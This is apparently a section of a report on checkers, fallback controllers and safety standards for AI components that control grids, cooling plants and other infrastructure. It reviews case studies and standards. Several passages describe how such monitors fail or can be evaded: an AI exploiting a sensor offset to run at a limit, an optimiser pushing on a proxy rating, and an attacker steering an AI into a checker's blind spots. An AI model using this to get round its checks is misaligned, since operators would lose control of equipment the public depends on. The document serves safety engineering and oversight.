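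The rules and the judge work together if the judge cannot approve anything the rules reject. An action then needs to pass the rules and draw no objection from the judge. Errors the judge misses leave the plant no worse off than with the rules alone, but false alarms disrupt operation. A controller that acts every 4 seconds makes 900 decisions an hour, so a judge that wrongly objects to 1% of them would interrupt it nine times an hour. This arrangement makes more sense for an agent that proposes a few plans a day.

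ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also cover, falls between the two. It fits a statistical model to records of an agent's past behaviour and estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. In household tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. On a grid, such a model would learn from years of ordinary operation but very few blackouts, so its estimates would be least reliable for the states that lead to blackouts.

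### How much a run without failures proves

In Malik's stress test, the layered controller survived all 20 episodes, but a controller that collapsed in 14% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Showing with similar confidence that collapses occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000 would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 200 five-minute steps each, that is less than six years of operation. A computer can easily simulate this, but gathering the same evidence on a real grid would take all of that time and expose customers to every failure.

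The larger number of episodes helps only if they resemble the conditions the grid will face. Three thousand episodes with one line out of service provide almost no evidence about storms that take out two lines. The traffic-light controller could have run for months in familiar traffic without revealing how badly it performed in lighter traffic.

Simulators also omit some grid behavior, such as oscillations that steady-state power flow calculations can't show. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* notes that a blackout ends the episode in Grid2Op. These trials therefore provide no evidence about restoring supply afterwards. Scoring by the number of steps survived distorts the results further, because a blackout at step 199 scores almost as well as no blackout.

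A harder test would use a simulated plant that differs from the checker's model of it. The checker would have slightly wrong line ratings, late measurements and a gauge that sticks. Engineers could increase these errors until the checker fails, which would show an operator how much error it can tolerate. The engineers could also replay each failed run after changing the design.

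## Operating records and accident reports

In August 2018, Google announced that an AI component was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. A working plant may have stuck sensors and badly written limits that its engineers don't know about, and a simulation can leave these out.

### Google's data-centre cooling

An earlier version, from 2016, only recommended settings. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so Google let the AI component act directly. The 2018 system works in five steps:

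1. Every five minutes, the AI component receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The AI component drops any action that it has little confidence in or that breaks the operators' list of safety constraints. From the rest, it picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. It sends this action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system tests it against a separate set of constraints.
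5. If the action passes, the local control system carries it out.

Operators can exit AI control at any time. The plant then falls back on conventional on-site rules, a kind of controller the industry has used for years.

The local check is probably more valuable, because a fault in the cloud software should not be able to disable it. But if both checks use the same wrong temperature limit or faulty thermometer, the second adds nothing. The announcement does not explain how the two lists differ.

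Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, even though Google had restricted the AI component to a narrow operating range. The savings are relative to the data centres' past performance, so they may include the effects of other changes. Gasparik and colleagues don't report how many actions either check rejected or how often operators switched back to the conventional rules. Their account is good evidence that an AI component can run useful equipment while a checker screens its actions, but it doesn't show how much the checker contributed to safety.

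### Two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives far more detail about a similar system. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a building-management company, at two sites. One was a university chiller plant, which cools water for several buildings, and the other contained a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI component had one minute to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

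The safety specification had 59 constraints on commands and 24 on later measurements. A rule that a chiller's set point must not exceed a certain temperature needs no prediction, so the AI component could always obey it. A rule that the supply water must stay at or below 45°F does need one. Ten neural networks predicted the measurement, and the AI component kept an action only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*,

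where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the spread of the ten predictions and *u* is the limit. If the average is 44.5°F and the spread is 0.3, the action passes. If the spread is 0.8, the action fails, because the networks disagree too much. The AI component tested up to 100,000 possible actions like this for each decision. The building's own control system then ran further safety checks and could change the action before passing it to the equipment.

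The first networks often ignored the proposed action completely. They had been trained on records from a conventional controller that rarely varied its settings, so they could predict the next measurement well from the state of the plant alone. A checker that uses such a model predicts the same result for every action, so it accepts or rejects them all. The average prediction error did not reveal this problem. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

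To fix it, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from the AI component's own operation. The conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data, but almost none of it showed what happens when the settings change. This problem is probably common in infrastructure, where most historical records come from controllers that behaved predictably.

New data had to come from experiments on the working plant, so in 5% of its decisions the AI component chose an action that looked promising but uncertain. The constraints still applied, but they depended on predictions, which are least reliable for unfamiliar actions.

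The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for deciding whether to turn off a chiller. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the decision required predicting whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. Luo and colleagues instead used fixed rules to decide how many chillers to run.

### When the specification is wrong

Luo and colleagues had trouble writing the constraints. Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, which left the AI component with no permitted action. Others were too strict. Several times, the conventional controller took actions that the specification did not allow the AI component to take, and Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the rules.

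When a trusted controller with a long record of safe operation breaks a rule, it makes sense to relax the rule. This is less safe as a general policy, because the controller may have been breaking a sound rule without consequences so far. Someone who understands the equipment has to decide whether the rule is sound.

Faulty sensors caused another problem. At one point the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, and the 45°F limit applied to the supply sensor. The AI component learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it is if the supply sensor was accurate. But if the supply sensor read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and any checker that used the same sensor would have approved the setting. An AI component that saves energy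 by running close to a limit will tend to use up any margin that a sensor error appears to give it.

### Handing back control in the buildings

The conventional controller ran the plant by default, and the AI component could act only after an operator had switched it on. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI component broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no permitted action. Either company could also switch the AI component off if its recommendations looked wrong, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

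The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for about three months at each site. The AI component used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site. It kept measurements within their constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. The energy savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the comparison was harder because it used the same weather and load conditions and a conventional controller that Trane had just improved.

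Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller from their analysis. This is sensible for measuring energy use, because the previous controller's effects linger, but data from those hours would have shown most clearly whether the fallback controller could take over smoothly. The paper also doesn't report the number of automatic handbacks, which would be the most useful figure for judging the safety design.

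The evidence had not grown much by 2026. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their own algorithm is similar to it. Whether the system counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to the safety argument.

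### Trains

Older checkers have much longer records, but they mostly supervise people or conventional software. On many automatic metro lines, one system drives the train while another, called automatic train protection, enforces speed limits and stopping points.

The protection system continually calculates how much track the train would need to stop. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, and the emergency brake takes 2 seconds to act and then slows the train by 1 m/s every second. The train covers 40 m before the brake acts and 200 m while braking, so it needs 240 m. If the clear track ahead is about to become shorter than that, the protection system applies the brake, whatever the driving software is doing.

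This uses the same reasoning and the same kinds of assumption as the water tank's threshold. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking rate, the train needs 440 m, so the designers have to assume a braking rate the train can achieve on poor rails.

Trains suit this method because a stopped train is usually safe and the track limits movement to one dimension. The driving software is also normally designed to stay within the limits, so the protection seldom has to intervene. A long safe record on a railway is good evidence for the braking calculation. It is much weaker evidence of how a checker would cope with an AI component that proposed unsafe actions every day, or of how one would perform on a power grid, which can't simply stop.

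### Fighter jets

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) supervises a human pilot. It was designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored terrain map and takes over at the last instant to avoid a crash.

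A system that prevents collisions with the ground intervenes unnecessarily less often if it waits until the last instant. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early would ruin missions and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when it has to prevent a collision with the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. These saves are unusually convincing because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 under high acceleration. The pilot might have woken up in time to avoid the ground, but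 could not be counted on to do so.

The saves do not establish how often the system works. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but one that worked only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A list of saves also omits crashes the system failed to prevent and nuisance activations, in which it took over unnecessarily.

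Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk, a defence news site. That is about 2.6 crashes a year. To estimate how much Auto GCAS has reduced the rate, one would also need the number of later crashes and the hours flown in each period.

Even a very good record in aircraft may not be good enough for an AI component. If pilots need the system 2.6 times a year and it fails 1% of the time, it fails about once in 40 years. An AI component that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If 1% of them were unsafe and the checker missed 1% of the unsafe ones, about ten unsafe actions a year would reach the plant. An attacker who controls an AI component may also be looking for the cases that the checker misses, whereas pilots want to avoid the ground.

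### Data centres leave the Virginia grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Within 82 seconds, data centres had taken about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. The official review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, explains how this happened. It is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. The review gives only the wider region, but PJM, which operates the grid there, places the event in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves most of Virginia.

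When a line has a fault, protective relays disconnect it, and automatic equipment then tries to reconnect it because many faults disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short drop in voltage. The relays ended each of the six drops within 0.07 seconds, as they should.

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over at once when the voltage drops. Many of these systems return to grid power within moments. Some data centres also count the drops, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three drops came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours.

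With less demand, the grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and its voltage to 7% above normal, neither of which was dangerous. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it.

It was wrong to assume that protecting each part would keep the whole system safe. The relays protected the line and the backup systems protected the servers, but together they removed demand equal to the output of a large power station. The data centres' decisions were not independent, because they responded to the same voltage drops and many used the same counting rule.

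In this incident, losing one line also removed 1,500 MW of demand. A standard N-1 check could easily miss this, because it normally assumes that demand stays the same. NERC notes that planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation, but not for losses of demand on this scale. A checker could include the effect only if the data centres told the grid operator how their backup systems respond.

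The grid company could also have spaced its attempts to reconnect the line so that three voltage drops never occurred within one minute, but customers would then have waited longer for the line to return after a fault that cleared by itself. Finding the conflict required looking at both sides' settings. NERC now recommends that grid companies consider possible losses of demand when they set up automatic reconnection.

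### The same failure on a larger scale

PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings on the July event, when a conductor came loose on a 230 kV line.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
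| Did the line protection work? | Yes | Yes |
| Return of the demand | Most stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

In 2026, the demand left the grid in two stages. Data centres' fallback systems first switched about 2,970 MW to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused other data centres to switch roughly another 1,100 MW just over a minute later. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the total because they are preliminary.)

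PJM's operating committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". For the data centres, the backup systems had worked. Power Magazine notes that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. An operator who judged the fallback by that log would therefore consider it successful.

The reports attribute the lost demand to how the data centres' power equipment responds to voltage changes, not to commands from an AI component, although the servers may well have been running AI software. NERC (2026) published a review of similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines about six months before the latest event.

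Checkers for AI components could produce the same effect. Suppose 1,000 buildings use the same AI component, and its checker hands control to a conventional controller whenever the weather data look wrong. One bad forecast could change all 1,000 buildings' electricity use within the same five minutes. If each building used 2 MW more under the conventional controller, demand would jump by 2,000 MW, even though each handover could be safe for the building itself. Random delays would help, provided every building can wait safely.

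### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. Its summary (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists several interacting causes, including oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected or quickly reduced their output. Voltage rose fast, and more generators disconnected in a cascade.

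Protective disconnections were an important part of the sequence, but the grid already had problems when they began. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that operators had dealt with two periods of oscillation in the preceding half-hour, and that their countermeasures unintentionally raised the voltage. A checker that tested those countermeasures only for their effect on oscillations would have approved them.

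Over 2.5 GW of wind and solar generation then suddenly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest's account of the panel's earlier factual report. Protection systems caused some of the disconnections, while others remained unexplained at that stage. More generators disconnected when the voltage on the 400 kV network passed 435 kV. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that small rooftop systems also disconnected.

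A disconnection can raise the voltage because the generator may have been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, and because a line that carries less power tends to have a higher voltage. As a simplified example, suppose ten power stations are set to disconnect at 435 kV, 436 kV and so on up to 444 kV, and each disconnection adds 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first station disconnects and the voltage rises to 436.5 kV. This disconnects the second station, which raises the voltage to 438 kV, and the process continues until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection added only 0.5 kV, the cascade would stop after the first. Whether a protective setting is safe for the grid therefore depends on the other stations' settings and on how strongly those stations affect the voltage.

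Some equipment may also have disconnected too early. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's investigation found "apparently improper" disconnections. According to slides from EPRI (2025), a US research institute, wind and solar plants on Spain's 400 kV network are typically set to disconnect when the voltage stays at about 1.11 times normal, or 444 kV, for about a second. The 435 kV in the factual report is lower, but the voltage at a plant's own terminals can differ from the voltage on the network, so this doesn't prove that the plants disconnected wrongly.

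As in Virginia, devices that protected individual pieces of equipment together made the whole grid less safe. The number of failures also mattered. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the combined circumstances went far beyond the N-1 criterion. It has an interest in this conclusion because it ran the grid that day, and the Spanish government's report also blames insufficient capacity to control voltage. Still, a grid that passes an N-1 check may collapse when several generators disconnect for the same reason.

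ENTSO-E's summary does not list an AI component among the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal, and the Spanish investigation ruled out a cyberattack. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Most of the automatic checks in the earlier timing comparisons could finish within 90 seconds, but the protective devices that disconnected the generators act without a checker's approval. A checker would have had to keep the grid from reaching the conditions that triggered those devices.

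### Malware in the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers in a refinery's protection system. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed it to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared normal. (These are allegations from an indictment, and no court has tested them.)

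The malware caused a fault instead, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) explains that a controller moved to a safe state because its internal validation had failed. The owner lost production, but there was no physical damage.

The assumptions that the protection system had integrity and was independent had both failed. The attackers were able to put their own code into it, and Jeffries and colleagues report that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the others and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. Anderson's requirement that nobody should be able to alter the monitor also applies to the protection system, and it covers outsiders as well as the AI component.

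The earlier calculation about shared causes assumed that 5% of failures affect both the fallback controller and the protection system. An attacker who can reach both, for example through a shared network, may deliberately disable them even if they run on separate equipment. The share could then be close to 100%.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an alarm that shows when someone has set a safety controller to accept new programs. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend mechanical protection, such as a pressure relief valve. Malware cannot reprogram a spring-loaded valve, but the valve can still stick or be too small.

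The cause of the shutdowns was not obvious from the refinery's records. The staff who supported the safety system did not at first recognise them as a cyberattack, and the owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures. If the staff had restarted the plant each time, the log would have shown a protection system working correctly.

People carried out this attack, and neither account mentions an AI component, but an AI component with access to the same network could be tricked into making the same kind of change. The surest way to prevent this is to give the component no connection to the safety controllers.

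### What operating records leave out

None of these official accounts, including PJM's slides on the July 2026 event, attributes a disturbance of physical infrastructure to a command from an AI component. This is weak evidence that no such command has ever caused one. In 2024, the grid's measurements showed that 1,500 MW of demand had disappeared, but NERC had to ask the data centres' owners why. The measurements would have looked the same if an AI component had ordered part of that reduction. Investigators can identify such a command only if the site records what its AI component proposed and what the checker decided.

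Operators rarely publish records of rejected actions, and a count alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose a checker rejects one in 1,000 of the 105,120 decisions that an AI component makes in a year. Those 105 or so rejections could be prevented accidents or false alarms, because the plant stays within its limits either way and nobody observes what the rejected actions would have done. Luo and colleagues' experience suggests that at least some rejections are unnecessary, since their constraints ruled out actions that the conventional controller took.

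Engineers can replay rejected actions in a simulator to estimate the harm they would have caused, provided the simulator doesn't use the checker's own model. Where a violation would cause only mild discomfort, as with some building temperature limits, engineers could also let a small random sample of rejected actions go ahead and measure the results. It would be irresponsible to do this with actions that might black out a city.

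Records of accepted actions can mislead too. Suppose a faulty checker lets the tank keep filling at 9.5 m, but the inflow is low that day and the water stops at 9.7 m. The record shows no violation, although the tank would have overflowed at the fastest inflow. Recording how little margin remained would reveal such near misses. NERC's review of 2024 similarly treated a nearly harmless grid event as a warning, but two years later the same kind of failure removed 2.5 times as much demand.

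Success stories and accident reports also rarely include the counts of both failures and successes needed to calculate a failure rate. Google and DeepMind chose to describe systems that worked, and they reported savings but not the number of rejected actions. Official investigators write about failures and rarely count how often the same equipment worked. PJM has recorded three large losses of data-centre demand in the Dominion zone since July 2024, but the failure rate depends on how many comparable line faults the zone had in that time. The rate would be one in 200 if there were 600 faults and one in two if there were six.

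## What standards bodies, regulators and researchers accept as assurance

Operators rarely publish how often their checkers reject an action, so anyone approving an AI component relies partly on expert judgement. Standards committees, government agencies and researchers have written down what they would accept, but they disagree about whether a trusted checker can make up for an unverified AI component, whether AI may perform safety functions itself, and which decisions should be left to people.

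### Approving the checker instead of the AI component

Engineers normally have to show that an aircraft's software is sound before it flies. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an alternative for functions that can't meet this requirement, such as neural networks or commercial software whose source code is unavailable. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones.

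The designer may leave the AI component unverified but must verify everything around it: the program that validates sensor data, the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller. The more harm a failure of the AI component could do, the more rigorous this verification has to be. The designer can then update the AI component after certification without repeating most of the work.

ASTM treats coverage as a set of operating states:

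*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = *D*<sub>RF</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>M</sub>.

*D*<sub>RF</sub> is the set of states in which at least one fallback controller will keep the system safe, and *D*<sub>M</sub> is the set in which at least one monitor will detect misbehaviour. The system may operate only in states that are in both sets. If the tank's gauge works between 1 m and 9.8 m, and the pump can prevent an overflow from any level below 9.4 m, the system may operate only when the level is between 1 m and 9.4 m.

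Designers should calculate coverage separately for each hazard. At some water level, the only working monitor might detect overfilling while the only working fallback protects the pump from running dry. A single calculation for all hazards could count that level as covered, although nothing would stop an overflow.

ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery, and to prevent harmful jolts when control switches between systems. It recommends that designers set their own acceptable false-alarm rate.

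The rule about staying within coverage is much harder to follow in infrastructure. A drone operator can keep the drone on the ground during a storm, but a power grid has to keep running even if its operator switches off the AI component. The grid may then be in a state for which nobody has proved any fallback controller safe.

ASTM lists the 2021 version as active, but that doesn't mean aviation regulators accept it. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's revision, and one of them is from the US Federal Aviation Administration. This shows some interest at the regulator, but not a decision to approve aircraft on this basis. One of ASTM's examples is the ground-collision avoidance system in F-16s, where the pilot is the unverified component.

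### The same idea for AI in general

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of high-risk AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would rest on a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. As with ASTM's method, the AI can remain a black box.

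They argue mainly that testing can't provide this kind of guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing is especially weak against attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the parts of such a guarantee by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. The tank's 10 m limit would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. A language model that interprets rules written in ordinary language is at level 2.

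They also give a simple formula for the effect of model errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An AI component that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If *ε*, the chance of a model error at each step, is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole year with a probability of at least 90%. For 99%, *ε* must be about one in 10 million. To show that from operating records with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million steps without a model error, or 285 years of operation. This calculation is pessimistic because many model errors are harmless. Still, even a correct proof can rely on a model with far too little evidence behind it to support the stated level of safety.

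### Harms that are hard to specify

Critics doubt that such guarantees can cover the most serious dangers from AI. Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, points out that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they could not use it to show that the landing would succeed.

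About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%. A proof of a checker's code is similarly limited because it depends on the assumptions about sensors, equipment and disturbances discussed earlier.

Dickson's other main objection is that some harms are too complex to model. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or how they will use it, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

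In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Engineers have to do that before they can write a specification anyway, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a proof then adds enough to justify the effort.

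*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that guarantees only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. The guarantee can also cover only a short period and be renewed when it expires, while a monitor compares the model with new measurements and switches to a backup if they don't match.

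This works well for the tank, because engineers who know how fast the water can rise can prove that the tank won't overflow. They don't need to predict how the water moves. It works much less well for misinformation. A model that allowed for everything a reader might do with an answer would predict possible harm from almost any answer, so the checker would reject nearly all of them.

Infrastructure has hazards at both ends of this range:

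| Hazard | What the specification needs | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tank overflow | A maximum water level | Fastest rise and pump delay |
| Line overload | The line's rating | Network layout, generation and demand |
| Mass disconnection | Limits on voltage and on sudden losses of demand or generation | Settings of equipment that other companies own |
| Unfair power cuts | An agreed order of priority | Which customers depend on electricity for their health |
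| Misleading chatbot answer | A definition of "misleading" | How each reader would interpret and use the answer |

The critics' argument is therefore weak against checks on line limits and tank levels, but it applies to some grid failures, such as the mass disconnections in Virginia and Iberia, which grid operators often lack the information to model.

Sometimes a narrower specification is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a way to recognise those pathogens, but not a simulation of the human body. The specification wouldn't cover unknown pathogens, just as a check of line flows on a power grid doesn't cover oscillations.

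Even a simple limit can stand in for something more complicated. A power line's megawatt rating, for example, is often a substitute for the temperature at which the wire sags too far. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can fail when a system optimises against them. An ordinary schedule may bring the line close to its rating for a few minutes a month, but an AI component that saves money by using spare capacity may keep it there all afternoon in a heatwave.

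### Keeping AI outside the safety function

The standards for industrial protection systems put less trust in AI. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for *functional safety*, which concerns the electronic systems that keep equipment safe, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade protection by *safety integrity level* (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or continuous use |
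|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that have to act no more than about once a year. Suppose the tank's owner will tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years, and the protection system has to act once in ten years. The system can then fail on at most 1 demand in 200, which is SIL 2. If a new AI component means the system has to act once a year, it can fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The AI's quality therefore still matters when the AI is kept out of the protection system.

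A checker could bring the demand back down, but IEC 61511 limits the credit that engineers may claim for protection within the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, however well that protection performs in tests. In this example, that credit brings the requirement back to 1 failure in 200 demands (SIL 2), provided the checker is independent of the AI component. To claim more, engineers would have to build the checker to the standard for protection systems.

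The standards require more than a low failure rate to earn a level. Because software doesn't wear out like a valve, they also set requirements for how engineers specify, write and test it. Machine learning fits these requirements badly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, explains that a learned function depends more on its data than on a written specification. Training can emphasise common cases and overlook the rare, extreme ones that a protection system exists to handle. If the function keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

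ISO/IEC doesn't make it a general rule to put a conventional protection system around an AI component, though there are good reasons to do so. Its report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. One of its stated purposes is to help developers use AI appropriately within safety functions.

AI may detect hazards that simpler devices miss. For example, a camera with a neural network might detect that someone has climbed into a machine from an unexpected side. A cautious design would let the network trigger a shutdown but never cancel one, so its errors could cause needless stops but not disable the other protection. If the owner relies on the network to reach a required SIL, however, engineers also need evidence of how often it misses hazards.

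IEC 61508 is being revised, but its second edition, from 2010, remains in force. The planned third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is still in development, and voting is listed as closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

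A draft from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards, and the draft covers it directly. Class II needs further methods, so the draft covers it only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The draft scope of Part 3 mentions all three classes, but its wording is too garbled to show how engineers should treat class III.

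TS 22440, the successor to the 2024 report, is also unfinished. One part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period ended in April 2026.

A high safety integrity level (SIL) provides little assurance against sabotage. Apart from requirements in the hazard and risk analysis, the new edition of IEC 61508 leaves deliberate attacks to separate security standards. Attackers could disable a protection system that meets its SIL, as the Triton malware was allegedly meant to do.

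### Leaving decisions to people

Some government agencies focus more on who makes the decision. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

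The most restrictive sentence is about language models: "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The stated reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can make up plausible but false information.

The advice on control is less strict. CISA tells operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but does not tell them to ban it. It also recommends that operators have ways to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so when the AI's outputs become unsafe or unreliable. A design with a checker and a conventional fallback controller fits this advice well, particularly if the AI component is not a language model.

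The best argument for human control is that people can notice when the specification is wrong. An operator may know that a line is close to a wildfire or that a gauge has been unreliable since its last repair. People also remain responsible for functional safety, according to CISA. Regular involvement maintains the skills they need in an emergency.

But an operator can't supervise every decision. A person can't meaningfully approve 900 actions an hour, and allowing even five minutes for a takeover, as in the earlier example, would leave most of the tank unusable. CISA recognises part of this problem, warning that faults in an AI system that controls equipment directly can escalate before operators notice, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

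Alarms can make human oversight worse. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI system catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal readings. If one reading in 10,000 shows a real fault, there will be about 100 false alarms for each true one, and operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests adding points at which a person steps in, for example when a value crosses a safety threshold. People can also set the specification and approve plans when there is time to consider them, while the checker and the fallback controller handle decisions that are too fast or too numerous for a person.

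### How much weight expert judgement deserves

Expert judgement can cover hazards for which no useful statistics exist. Someone who has run refineries for 30 years may know that operators bypass a certain type of alarm or that a valve sticks in cold weather. Standards committees can collect such knowledge from many plants. Experts can also judge whether evidence from one field, such as the F-16 record, applies to another, such as power grids.

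Some of the statements about AI in these documents rest on very little data. CISA gives no failure rate to support "almost certainly", and ISO/IEC notes that information on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems is limited. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper written partly by people who developed the approaches it recommends. Several of the companies that contributed to CISA's guidance sell security products. The advice in these documents may still be right, but it can't replace measurements of how often a checker fails.

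Agreement between experts can also look stronger than it is. The IEC 61508 drafts refer readers to ISO/IEC's work on AI, so the two are partly the same judgement and could share a wrong assumption.

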